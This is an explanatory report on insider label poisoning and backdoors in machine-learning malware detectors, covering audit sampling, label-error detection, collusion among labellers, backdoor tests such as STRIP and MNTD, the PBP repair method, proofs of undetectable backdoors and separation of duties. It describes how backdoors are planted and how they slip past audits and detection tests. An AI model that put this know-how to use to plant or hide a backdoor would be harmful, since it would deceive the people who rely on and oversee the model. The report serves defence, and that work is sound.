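Comparing human labels with antivirus engines' results takes little work because the vendor usually has those results already. The vendor can review the files that a person labeled benign but several engines flag. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, counts an app as malware if at least four engines flag it. According to the paper, requiring more engines makes the labels more reliable but misses much more malware. A vendor looking for suspicious overrides can set a low threshold because each false alarm adds only one review.

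This comparison works badly on new malware because sometimes no engine flags it at first, so the vendor should repeat the comparison after a few months. Engines' verdicts can also change later. *LAMDA* compared older and newer scan results for the same Android apps and found that some apps once flagged now count as benign, so an honest label may disagree with the engines years after it was assigned. Agreement with the engines doesn't prove that a label is correct either, since Yang and colleagues found that small changes to malware can substantially reduce the number of VirusTotal engines that flag it.

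### How many labels to audit

Few vendors could afford a second label for every file, so they have to audit a sample. Suppose that a share p of the labels is false and an auditor establishes the true verdict for each label picked. One random pick lands on a correct label with probability 1 − p. In a large set the picks are practically independent, so all n picks land on correct labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false label is therefore about:

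1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of labels that are false | Labels checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 97% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If a small share p of the labels is false, an auditor needs about 3/p random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. Ten honest checks would probably expose poisoning at the 30% rate in D'Onghia and colleagues' insider experiment. If only 0.1% of the labels are false, or 64 in an update set of 64,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. At half an hour each, they would take 1,500 hours of expert work for every update.

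### Auditing where the harm concentrates

The auditor can find false labels far more easily by checking those that staff changed from malicious to benign. A backdoor that lets malware through by dirty-label poisoning needs false "benign" labels, and a labeller has to enter them. Suppose the record shows 2,000 such changes among the 64,000 labels, and all 64 false labels are among them. False labels then make up 3.2% of the changes, compared with 0.1% of the whole set. Checking 100 of the changed labels at random has a 96% chance (1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one false label, compared with about 10% for 100 random checks across the whole set.

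The 2,000 changes would not include a file that a labeller called benign from the start, so the auditor should also check files that a person labelled benign but an engine or the current detector flagged. The auditor should still check a few files from the rest of the set, in case there are false labels elsewhere.

A bad decision that labels a large group of files is easier to catch by sampling files than by sampling decisions, because every file in the group is another chance to find it. If the 2,000 changes came from 500 decisions and one of those decisions produced all 64 false labels, a random check of 100 decisions has only a 20% chance of including the bad one. A random check of 100 files has a 96% chance of including at least one file it mislabeled.

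So far the auditor has recognised every false label. A real reviewer misses some, especially if the malware is new or well disguised. If the reviewer recognises a share s of the false labels, each check succeeds with probability p × s, and the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

| Share of false labels the reviewer recognises | 100 checks among the 2,000 changes | 100 checks over all 64,000 labels |
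|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 10% |
| 70% | 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% |
| 0% (the reviewer is colluding) | 0% | 0% |

Extra checks can make up for an honest reviewer's mistakes, but not for a reviewer who has agreed to let the files pass. An honest reviewer who recognises half of the false labels needs about 200 checks instead of 100 to get back to 96%.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent. If the 64 files are all variants of one program, as they may be, a reviewer who is fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest. If there is a 30% chance that the reviewer can't recognise this kind of malware at all, the chance of success is about 67% (0.7 × 96%), and it can't rise above 70% however many files that reviewer checks. Sharing the checks among reviewers with different specialities helps more than checking more files.

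A vendor can estimate s, the share of false labels a reviewer corrects, by planting known false labels in the reviewer's queue and counting the corrections. If the reviewer corrects 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, give or take about 13 points. The vendor must keep the planted labels out of the training data.

### Software that looks for wrong labels

People can check hundreds of files per update, while software can score all 64,000 and suggest which to check first. Dirty-label poisoning relies on a mismatch between an example's content and its label, which the software can look for. Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), who tested backdoors in software that understands spoken commands, explain in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* that this mismatch leaves the attack open to filtering. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues likewise describe filtering the training data as effective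 against many dirty-label attacks on image models.

One method compares a file's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours, the files whose features are most similar. The score is the share of neighbours with a different label. If a file is labelled "benign" and 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "malicious", its score is 0.85.

Confident learning uses a model's predictions instead. The vendor splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, so that every file gets a score from a model that was not trained on it. The method then sets a threshold for each label, based on the average score of files with that label. If files labelled malicious have an average malware score of 0.90, the method lists a file labelled benign that scores 0.96 as a probable error. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which concerns medical images, warns that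 confident learning can miss many wrong labels, particularly when those labels have already made the model worse.

Confident learning can also miss the mislabelled files that create a backdoor. In the earlier counting example, all 200 mislabelled files carry the same mark. When confident learning holds back one-fifth of the data, about 160 of them remain in training. The model can learn from these that the mark means "benign", and then predict the same false label for the 40 or so that were held back. Holding files back works against scattered mistakes, but here the training files contain the same mistake as the files being checked.

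*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured how much this matters for FLIP, the label-only attack on image classifiers. With 3% of the labels changed, the researchers ran the same neighbour check on three versions of the image features and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

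| Where the image features came from | AUROC for dog pictures attacked to look like cats |
|---|---|
| A network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| A public network that had never seen the dataset's labels | 0.967 |
| The first network's design, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, not a defence, because a vendor with correct labels would have nothing to check. The same network design worked very well without the false labels, which shows that training on them had caused the trouble. For malware, the equivalent would be features that software computes by fixed rules, or an older detector trained before the suspect labels arrived. An older detector would be less useful if the insider had been falsifying labels for months, or if the vendor were retraining to correct that detector's mistakes.

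A high score for finding false labels did not guarantee a safe model. Confident learning had a higher AUROC than the researchers' best check on two of four attacks. But for dogs and cats, after the researchers deleted the suspect images and retrained, it left 2.6 times as much of the attack working as their check did. Their check removed one attack completely and left about a quarter of each of the other three. It was also the first to fail when the attacker knew the defence. A vendor therefore needs to test the trained model as well as check the labels.

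Deleting suspect files can also discard useful data. For one attack, the best check removed 6% of the images, while a defence that Jha and colleagues had recommended removed 20% of every class. In an update set of 64,000 files, those shares would be 3,840 and 12,800 files, many of them correctly labelled. The unusual files among them may be a malware detector's only examples of a new threat. Sending suspect files to an analyst takes longer but keeps them. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* describes earlier work that repeatedly selects the most likely errors for expert review. It also reports that wrong labels often lie near the boundary between classes, where experts are presumably least certain too.

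No method for detecting wrong labels is best in every case. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared methods on image and tabular data in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. The most reliable one averaged a model's predictions over the whole of training and measured how far another label outscored the assigned one. It relies on networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. The method may do worse against a backdoor than against the accidental errors it was built for, because the mark shared by a backdoor's mislabelled examples is also a general pattern.

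### Tests on apps and malware

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026), the largest recent test on apps, gave a discouraging result. It examined 870,514 apps labelled "removed" or "stable" according to whether they were still in Google's store at a later date. These labels are poor evidence of wrongdoing, because a developer may withdraw a harmless app and spam may go unnoticed.

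Three methods looked for unusual apps, apps labelled differently from their neighbours, and apps that a model classified differently from their labels. All three flagged 7,598 apps. Excluding these apps did not improve the model that predicts removals, and excluding more made it worse.

The methods had found a real pattern, though. Among removed apps that two malware-scanning tools independently confirmed as malicious, flagged apps appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate. A model trained only on flagged apps did far worse than guessing on ordinary apps, so the link between features and labels among flagged apps was largely reversed. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues treat a flag as "a suspicion, not a verdict," and they had no record of why any app had left the store.

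Disguised malware causes many honest labeling errors. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, cite research in which obfuscation (changes that hide how a program works) altered the family name that antivirus engines gave to 60% to 75% of Android malware samples. Their system sets aside the files whose labels are hardest for a model to learn, then uses the model to suggest new labels. It named the right family for 87% of samples when 30% were obfuscated, and for 72% when 70% were.

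These errors concern which family a malicious file belongs to, and a wrong family name does not let malware through. But the work exposes a weakness in any check that treats hard-to-learn labels as suspect, since rare families are also hard to learn. One dataset Zhang and colleagues mention has 1,530 samples of its largest family and 14 of a small one, and a checker could easily mistake the labels on those 14 for errors. Letting a model replace labels automatically is also risky if an insider may have poisoned it.

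Defences have done worse in tests against deliberate poisoning of malware detectors. Yang and colleagues tried six defences against false labels induced by an outsider, and the best one reduced the attack's success rate only from 92% to 82%. Lan and colleagues found that defences against their disguised apps could reduce detection too much for a working product. Both attacks came from outsiders who altered files, so the results don't measure how well a label audit would catch an employee, but they are a good reason not to let software replace human checks of sampled labels.

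### Estimating each labeller's errors

When several people label the same files, their disagreements can be used to estimate how often each person makes mistakes. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979 to work out patients' true answers from recorded ones, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). It describes each labeller with a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For example, one labeller might call 10% of malware benign and 5% of benign files malicious.

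Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the method begins with a rough guess, such as the majority verdict on each file. It estimates each labeller's error rates from that guess, then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to reliable labellers. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

The calculation assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. For labellers A and B:

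P(A and B both say "benign" | malicious) = P(A says "benign" | malicious) × P(B says "benign" | malicious)

Colluding labellers break this assumption. Suppose that A, B and C are each right 90% of the time, and that malicious and benign files are equally common. A and B have agreed to call a piece of malware benign, and C honestly calls it malicious. If the file were benign, the probability of these three verdicts would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. If it were malicious, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. The method therefore gives odds of nine to one that the file is benign and treats C's verdict as a mistake.

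If the method accounted for B copying A's verdict, it would count the pair as one person. The odds would then be even, and the file would go to another expert. Because it counts them separately, the two dishonest labellers look accurate and C, who is honest, looks careless. If A and B do this on 64 of 2,000 shared files, C's apparent error rate rises by about three percentage points.

The method can also miss a labeller acting alone. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), it assumes that people behave consistently and that their answers depend only on a file's true label. A colluding labeller answers honestly about almost every file, and 64 false verdicts among 20,000 files add only 0.3 percentage points to an error rate, which would be hard to notice.

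Comparing pairs of labellers can help detect collusion if the vendor has established the correct labels separately. Two people who each independently mislabel 10% of 2,000 malicious files should both be wrong on about 20 of them. If they agree to mislabel 64 files and make independent errors on the rest, the number rises to about 83. But honest colleagues also make the same mistakes because they share the same training, read the same engine reports and struggle with the same disguised files. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* calls Dawid and Skene's model a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful. Vendors can probably best use the model to find labellers who need training and kinds of file that need a specialist.

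### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Every large set of labels contains mistakes. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues cite research by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), who found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used datasets. Vendors don't publish comparable figures, but at that rate an update set of 64,000 labels would contain about 2,100 honest mistakes. If an insider added 64 false labels to that set, about 97% of the wrong labels would still be honest mistakes.

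At the same error rate, the 2,000 changes from malicious to benign would include about 64 honest mistakes alongside the 64 deliberate false labels, so a false label among them would be equally likely to be honest or deliberate. Analysts usually override a verdict because a file is difficult, so the honest error rate is probably higher among these changes, and a false label is probably less likely to be deliberate.

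Even with no insider, 100 checks among those changes would find at least one false label about 97% of the time, so a vendor learns little about wrongdoing from finding one. The number of false labels is only slightly more informative. An honest team would average about three in 100 checks, and the 64 deliberately false labels would raise that to about six. But an honest team would still reach six or more in roughly one audit out of nine.

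Comparing staff with each other can mislead in the same way. Suppose 40 honest labellers each get 5% of files wrong, and the vendor audits 100 files from each. There is a 68% chance that at least one of them will have ten or more errors, twice the average, just by chance. A labeller who handles the hardest files is more likely than the others to have that many.

A pattern in the false labels is better evidence of deliberate mislabelling than their number. If they all mark malicious files as benign, involve files that share an unusual feature, come from one person and lack recorded evidence, they are hard to explain by chance. They can still have an innocent cause. An analyst who specialises in one company's software might misjudge a string of similar files, and a faulty tool might give several people the same wrong answer.

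The inquiry should therefore start with the files. Someone uninvolved can relabel every file that shares the suspicious feature, regardless of who labelled it first, and check whether a rule, a tool or an engine's verdict changed at about the same time. If the errors still point to one person, the company should hear that person's explanation and look for evidence outside the labels, such as payments or contact with whoever submitted the files. Meanwhile, it can leave the disputed files out of the update without accusing anyone. Even leaving out all 2,000 changed files would shrink the set by only about 3%.

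## Testing and repairing the model before release

An audit of labels will miss some false labels, and whoever runs training can evade it by using files the auditors never saw. The vendor therefore also has to test the finished detector, and high accuracy on ordinary files is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* tests 16 ways of poisoning an older EMBER dataset. On average, the resulting detectors classified 97.6% to 98.0% of ordinary test files correctly, but their evasion rates ranged from 6% to 99%. The detectors with the 99% evasion rate were slightly more accurate on ordinary files than those with the 6% rate.

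A tester who knew the trigger could add it to a few hundred malicious files and see the problem at once. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because even a four-byte mark has about 4.3 billion possible values.

### Comparing the update with an honest one

The obvious comparison for a new detector is the one it will replace. The table gives the rates that D'Onghia and colleagues plotted for their insider experiment, using the conservative stopping rule and the most effective trigger for each network. (Their text gives two of the detection rates as one point higher.)

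| Network and measure | Old detector | After an honest update | After a backdoored update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvastNet, detection rate | 84% | 98% | 85% |
| AvastNet, false positive rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| MalConv, detection rate | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| MalConv, false positive rate | 5% | 3% | 6% |

Both backdoored updates catch slightly more malware than the old detectors. The MalConv update also raises slightly more false alarms, which a manager might attribute to churn. The conservative rule is designed to pass this comparison.

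An honest update is a much harder standard for a backdoored model to meet. The backdoored AvastNet's detection rate is 13 percentage points lower than the honest update's, so it misses about 520 more of the 4,000 malicious test files. The backdoored MalConv's detection rate is only 2 points lower, or about 80 files. Its false positive rate is a clearer warning, at twice that of the honest update.

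Two untampered training runs might also differ by 2 points, so a vendor would need to do several to learn what gap is normal.

The comparison probably works best against heavy poisoning, such as the 30% rate in this experiment. At a 1% rate, Xin and colleagues measured a drop of less than 0.3 points. A drop that small would be easy to miss, even when compared with an untampered update.

### Retraining in parallel

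To make this comparison, a vendor needs an update that insiders have not tampered with. A separate team could produce one by retraining the old detector on labels it had checked independently of the regular labellers. If the separate team used the regular team's labels unchecked, both detectors could learn the same backdoor and the comparison would not reveal it.

With a second detector, the vendor can also compare verdicts file by file, which may expose attacks too small to affect the overall rates. Suppose the regular update set contains 32,000 benign files and 64 marked malicious files with false "benign" labels. A second detector with the unpoisoned MalConv's rates would flag about 61 of the 64, along with 960 harmless files. Reviewers would examine about 1,020 files instead of 32,064. After release, the vendor could run both detectors on incoming files and investigate malware that only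 the second one catches.

Each update requires at least one more training run, but checking the labels is far more expensive. At half an hour per file, independently checking an update set of 64,000 files would take 32,000 hours, or about a year's work for 18 analysts. Rechecking only the 2,000 labels that staff changed from malicious to benign in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours.

One option, which takes no analyst time, is to leave those 2,000 files out of the second team's training data. The second detector will then make more mistakes on the difficult files that honest analysts had corrected, and it will still learn from any malicious file that a labeller marked benign from the start.

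Repeating the run on the same data is still useful for checking the person who runs training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for customers who pay cloud companies to train their models. The method divides training into short stretches and has several companies repeat some of them from the same starting point. Honest results differ only by chance, so a model that is also learning a backdoor stands out. In tests on image classifiers where half of the simulated companies were dishonest, the method identified 99.6% of the dishonest ones.

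If n trainers take part and they repeat m stretches of k steps each, the extra work is:

extra training steps = m × k × (n − 1)

In the worst case, the attacker plants the backdoor in a single step. If the full run has T steps, the chance that the repeated stretches include that step is:

m × k / T

Suppose a 90,000-step training run is divided into 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, and three trainers each run the same 9 stretches. The two extra runs of each stretch add 36,000 steps, or 40% of the original work, and have a 20% chance of covering a single tampered step. Repeating every stretch this way would be certain to cover it but would triple the total work. Most backdoors should be easier to catch, because a model can forget a backdoor unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it.

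Jia and colleagues assume that the dishonest trainers do not collude and that the shared training data is sound. Their method can therefore expose an update manager who secretly changes the data or procedure, but not a labeller whose false labels are already in the shared data. They tested it on images and text, not malware.

### Looking for poisoned training files

Some tests use the trained model to search its own training files. Before a neural network classifies a file, it converts the file into a list of internal numbers called activations. A backdoored network may label both a genuine benign program and a marked malicious one "benign", but based on different features, so the two programs' activations may differ.

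Activation clustering takes all the files labelled benign and groups them by the activations they produce in the network. A small, separate group suggests that the network has learned to classify those files as benign for a different reason than the rest, and an analyst can then check what they have in common.

The spectral signatures method looks for the same difference without sorting files into groups. It finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. If h(x) is the list of activations for file x and h̄ is the average list for files with the same label, the file's score is:

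score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

If the poisoned files differ enough from the rest, they account for much of the variation and get the highest scores, so the vendor can remove or review them.

Both methods need the files the model was actually trained on. They suit a search for a dishonest labeller, because the vendor has that labeller's files in its own records. But an update manager who trained the model on other files could give the tester a clean set instead. Jia and colleagues also note that some newer attacks avoid producing the distinct activations that both methods rely on.

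Grouping worked well in a test on a network intrusion detector reported in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026). The researchers set one feature of malicious traffic to a value that never occurred in normal traffic, then labelled that traffic as benign. The detector scored 99.38% on clean data and learned the backdoor almost perfectly. The researchers then grouped the traffic it classified as benign by how much each feature had contributed to the classification. All 3,233 examples in one group had the unusual value, compared with only 3 of the 38,642 in the other.

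This is dirty-label poisoning of a security product, so it is closer to the insider's attack than most image experiments. But the attacker made the trigger easy to find, because simply counting the values in that feature would also have exposed it.

Triggers that resemble normal data are much harder to find. *Trigger Value Selection* tested a filter called Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags files that quickly end up alone. On the older EMBER data, it caught every poisoned file in an attack with a 98% evasion rate but none in another with an 87% evasion rate. Both were clean-label attacks, and the filter used the files' features, not their activations. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that data is safe because one filter found nothing.

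### Testing the finished model

STRIP mixes a file with many clean ones and checks whether the detector's verdict stays suspiciously stable. Mixing in parts of other programs should lower the detector's confidence in its verdict on an ordinary file, but a strong backdoor trigger may keep the verdict at "benign" regardless of what is mixed in.

STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy. If p is the probability that the detector assigns to "malicious", the entropy is:

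H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the detector's output is 1 bit when it gives a 50% probability that a file is malicious, and about 0.08 bits when it gives 1% or 99%. A file is suspect if the output has low entropy for every mixture of that file with clean files. The test requires a supply of clean files, and it can find a backdoor only if one of the files it examines carries the trigger.

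Images can easily be mixed by overlaying them, but D'Onghia and colleagues had to mix programs by cutting them into blocks and choosing each block at random from one of two files. They tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 marked files, mixing each with 100 others. The entropies of the two groups differed somewhat but overlapped too much to identify the marked files reliably. The researchers suspect that mixing often destroyed the trigger.

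Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) can test a malware detector for a backdoor without a file that contains the trigger. The tester trains many small-scale copies of the detector, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their responses to chosen inputs. The tester then applies this classifier to the suspect detector's responses. D'Onghia and colleagues trained 400 copies of MalConv, half of them with backdoors, and the method did little better than guessing. They think it failed because the copies had learned only simple triggers, while the suspect detector had learned a more elaborate one.

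D'Onghia and colleagues tested STRIP and MNTD against the clean-label attack that had fooled MalConv every time. They did not try either method on the dirty-label backdoors because they had found an easy way to remove those. It is therefore unclear how well either method would detect a simple backdoor planted by a labeller.

MNTD can work well when the backdoor resembles those it was trained on. In slides presenting *PBP*, MNTD has an AUROC of 0.960 against a conventional backdoor in an Android detector. Against the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack, which protects one malware family, its AUROC was below 0.557, barely better than guessing.

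Neural Cleanse, another well-known method, doesn't suit malware detectors in its standard form. For each possible answer, it finds the smallest change that makes a model give that answer to other inputs. A backdoor should make one answer unusually easy to reach, so Neural Cleanse flags an answer if the size of its change is more than two typical deviations from the median. But a malware detector has only two answers. If their changes have sizes a and b, the median is (a + b)/2 and both sizes are |a − b|/2 from it. That distance is then the typical deviation, so neither answer can be flagged, however much a and b differ.

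Whoever controls training can also weaken these tests. Jia and colleagues found that changing one training setting caused Neural Cleanse to miss half of the backdoored image models, even though it was designed to find the kind of trigger in those models.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains two general weaknesses of tests that use only the finished model. A backdoor planted at a low poisoning rate can work well yet leave too faint a trace to detect. A clean model can also raise a false alarm if one class has unusually strong features of its own. The paper proposes suppressing each class's normal features, so that any strong signal left probably comes from a trigger. Malware has many strong features of its own, so the second weakness probably matters for malware detectors too.

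### Repairing a suspect detector

A vendor that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. D'Onghia and colleagues neutralised the simple-trigger backdoors in their study, including the dirty-label ones, by retraining the poisoned detectors on a small clean dataset. They do not report the size of that dataset or the evasion rates after retraining.

If that result holds for commercial detectors, an update by honest staff might remove a backdoor that an insider planted earlier, even if nobody suspected it. The insider would then have to keep poisoning later updates, which would give the vendor more chances to notice. The result is also a reason to rebuild the detector after a labeller or update manager leaves under suspicion.

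Ordinary retraining does not always work, however. *PBP* tested it on two clean-label attacks and proposed a stronger repair, which also needs a supply of clean files but no knowledge of the trigger. It has two stages:

1. The vendor trains a new network on clean files while pushing the average and spread of its activations towards those of the suspect detector. The parameters that this training pushes hardest are the likeliest to support the backdoor.
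2. The vendor adds random noise to the suspect detector and retrains it on clean files. In every other pass, it reverses the updates to the suspected parameters, so that they move away from the values that ordinary training would restore.

The reversed update is:

new parameters = old parameters − η × m × gradient

η is the step size, the gradient is the direction in which the loss on clean files rises fastest, and m is −1 for suspected parameters and 1 for the others. Reversing every pass would damage normal detection, so the method alternates reversed passes with ordinary ones.

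The table gives results at a 1% poisoning rate, with clean files equal to 10% of the training data.

| Measure | Windows programs | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate of the poisoned detector | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Evasion rate after ordinary retraining | 99.5% | 100% |
| Evasion rate after *PBP* | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| Evasion rate of a detector trained without poison | Up to 90% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary accuracy before *PBP* | 98.9% | 98.6% |
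| Ordinary accuracy after *PBP* | 96.5% | 96.9% |

In the Windows tests, the trigger evaded even an unpoisoned detector up to 90% of the time (fourth row). Most of the evasion therefore did not come from poisoning, and retraining on clean files was unlikely to remove it. The Android results are better evidence that ordinary retraining can fail, because an unpoisoned detector almost never missed apps carrying the trigger.

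Only some of the Android tests in *PBP* came close to the reduction from 100% to "almost 0%" described in its abstract. On Windows programs, 15% to 18% of the marked malware still evaded detection at every poisoning rate tested.

The repair also lowers accuracy, and *PBP* attributes this to harmless files that the repaired detector flags as malicious. Half of the Windows test files are benign, so a loss of 2.4 points would mean new false alarms on nearly 5% of them. Kaspersky worries about false alarms on even one file in a million. In the Android test at a 1% poisoning rate, further training on clean files raised accuracy from 96.9% to about 97.7% and lowered the evasion rate to 8%. A vendor would probably still use such a repair as a stopgap while it trained a replacement.

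A vendor also cannot easily tell whether a repair has worked. Researchers can measure the evasion rate because they chose the trigger, but a vendor can't do this if it never found the trigger. It can test its repair method on a private copy of the detector with a known backdoor planted in it, but success on the copy does not guarantee success against a different trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

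Better tests may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For every such test, the following difference must be negligible:

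| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) |

A test that meets this description is useless, because it flags honest models about as often as backdoored ones.

If testers can only submit inputs and read the answers, the proof shows that a trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If testers can also read every parameter and all the training data, the proof covers only particular kinds of simple model, including networks with a single hidden layer. In that case it assumes that certain mathematical problems, some related to those behind modern encryption, are too hard to solve efficiently.

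A vendor can read its own detector's parameters, so the second situation applies, and the 2022 proof does not cover deep networks such as MalConv. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some deep networks. These networks must take whole numbers from a limited range as inputs, begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses those inputs, and neither stretch nor shrink differences too much in the later layers. Within a small margin of error, even a tester with unlimited computing power could not distinguish the backdoored models from honest ones.

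This backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output. It does not necessarily let the owner get any chosen malware past a detector, and the altered file would also have to remain a working program. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoors. Someone without the secret key could efficiently find inputs that fooled the model at least as well as the backdoor did.

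These theorems are about people who control training. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor made by poisoning data probably would not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can find such backdoors. A labeller who can only change labels is therefore in a weaker position than an expert update manager. But the tests a vendor actually runs may miss a backdoor that another test could find.

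"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) also suggests checking how a model was trained instead of inspecting the finished model. The paper's backdoors that stay hidden even under full inspection depend on the trainer choosing random numbers dishonestly. Someone else can supply those numbers, or several parties can generate them together, in which case only one party needs to be honest. The trainer must then prove that the training run used the numbers correctly. Such proofs currently take much more computing than the training itself, so a vendor might prefer to have a colleague repeat the run with the same numbers. Neither approach helps if the agreed training data is already poisoned.

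Retraining doesn't guarantee protection against an expert trainer either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive further training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

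One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives the original problem. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

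The trick relies on a rule that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for problems whose true labels nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions or shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the difference between malicious and benign software follows such a pattern, and it probably doesn't. They also describe work by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), who modelled the problem as a game between attacker and defender and found that defence is possible only in some cases.

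### Who controls the trusted set

Most of these checks and repairs need a trusted set, a small collection of files whose labels someone has verified independently of the people under suspicion. If a colluding labeller can add marked malware to that set and label it benign, retraining on the set will reinforce the backdoor. *PBP* assumes that the defender can ensure the trusted files are clean, perhaps through third-party labelling, and leaves the effect of poisoned files to future research.

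Files drawn at random from the update set to test and repair the model can still have false labels. If 0.1% of the labels in the set are false, a random sample of 1,000 files has a 63% chance of containing at least one false label (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). People outside the regular labelling and training teams need to choose the files and check their labels, because a dishonest update manager could leave out the malware that would reveal or weaken a backdoor.

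Correctly labeled benign programs also strengthen a backdoor if they carry its trigger. *PBP* suggests that benign files resembling the trigger can help a detector retain a backdoor during repair. Collecting benign files from clean installations and directly from software publishers is therefore safer than taking them from a platform where anyone can upload a file.

Checking time depends on how many files the repair needs, at half an hour per file. In some Android tests, *PBP* worked with 983 apps, or 1% of the training data, which would take about 490 hours to check. It did not need examples of every malware family. The main Windows tests used 10% of a much larger dataset, or about 60,000 files, which would take 30,000 hours. The vendor would also have to keep adding new files as malware changes.

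## Dividing authority over training and updates

A trusted set protects the detector only if the people who set everyday labels cannot change it. The vendor also has to divide the rest of the work so that no single person can label files, train the detector, test it and release it. The simulated insider in D'Onghia and colleagues' experiment controlled both labels and training. An employee who controls only one of them needs a different attack or an accomplice.

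NIST (2025) calls poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against" in AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning. NIST suggests protecting training data with ordinary security measures such as access controls, and also checking the data and keeping records of where it came from.

### Who can do what

Separation of duties means splitting a process among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. It is a control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures for government systems. NIST claims only that separation helps to reduce abuse "without collusion", according to the explanation reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. Under the requirement in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must write down which duties it separates, then set people's access to match.

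Enforcing separation of duties through access controls matters more than writing it into policy. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, draw on more than 3,000 insider incidents and warn that staff can easily get around a separation that exists only as policy. If a security company bars labellers from confirming their own verdicts, the labelling tool can enforce the rule by rejecting a confirmation from the account that set the verdict. The training system can also reject any dataset that another person has not approved, and the company can deny the person who starts the run permission to edit the data.

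Least privilege means giving people only the access their current job requires. Gardner and colleagues found that organisations often grant new access when someone changes jobs but forget to remove the old. A labeller who moves to the update team and keeps the old permissions can both label training data and manage updates, which is the combination D'Onghia and colleagues tested. The company should therefore check permissions at every job change and at least once a year.

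One case in the CERT guide resembles a backdoor in a detector. A computer specialist at an investment bank wrote a program that helped traders judge the risk of bonds, and later became a trader there. Angry with management, she altered the program so that deals became riskier in steps too small for the traders to notice. She planned for the bank and its customers to lose $1 million over a year. A programmer who was modifying the code noticed the tampering, and the repair cost $50,000. A detector's parameters contain no readable instructions, so a colleague is unlikely to find a backdoor by reading them.

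Gardner and colleagues also observe that some organisations review changes strictly while they build a system but less strictly once it is in use, which gives technical insiders an opportunity. A malware detector is in that later phase for most of its lifetime, because the vendor keeps retraining it.

The common controls constrain different people:

| Control | Whom it constrains most | What gets past it |
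|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | An update manager who could otherwise choose the data, run the training and pass the result | Two people who cooperate |
| Least privilege | Staff who change jobs, and engineers with broad access to the label database | Misuse of access that the job does require |
| Two-person approval | An analyst whose verdict would otherwise be final, and the person who approves releases | A colluding or careless reviewer |
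| Vetting | New recruits, and people who can sign a release | Someone with a clean record who turns dishonest later |
| Activity monitoring | Database administrators and whoever runs training | False labels that a labeller enters during normal work |

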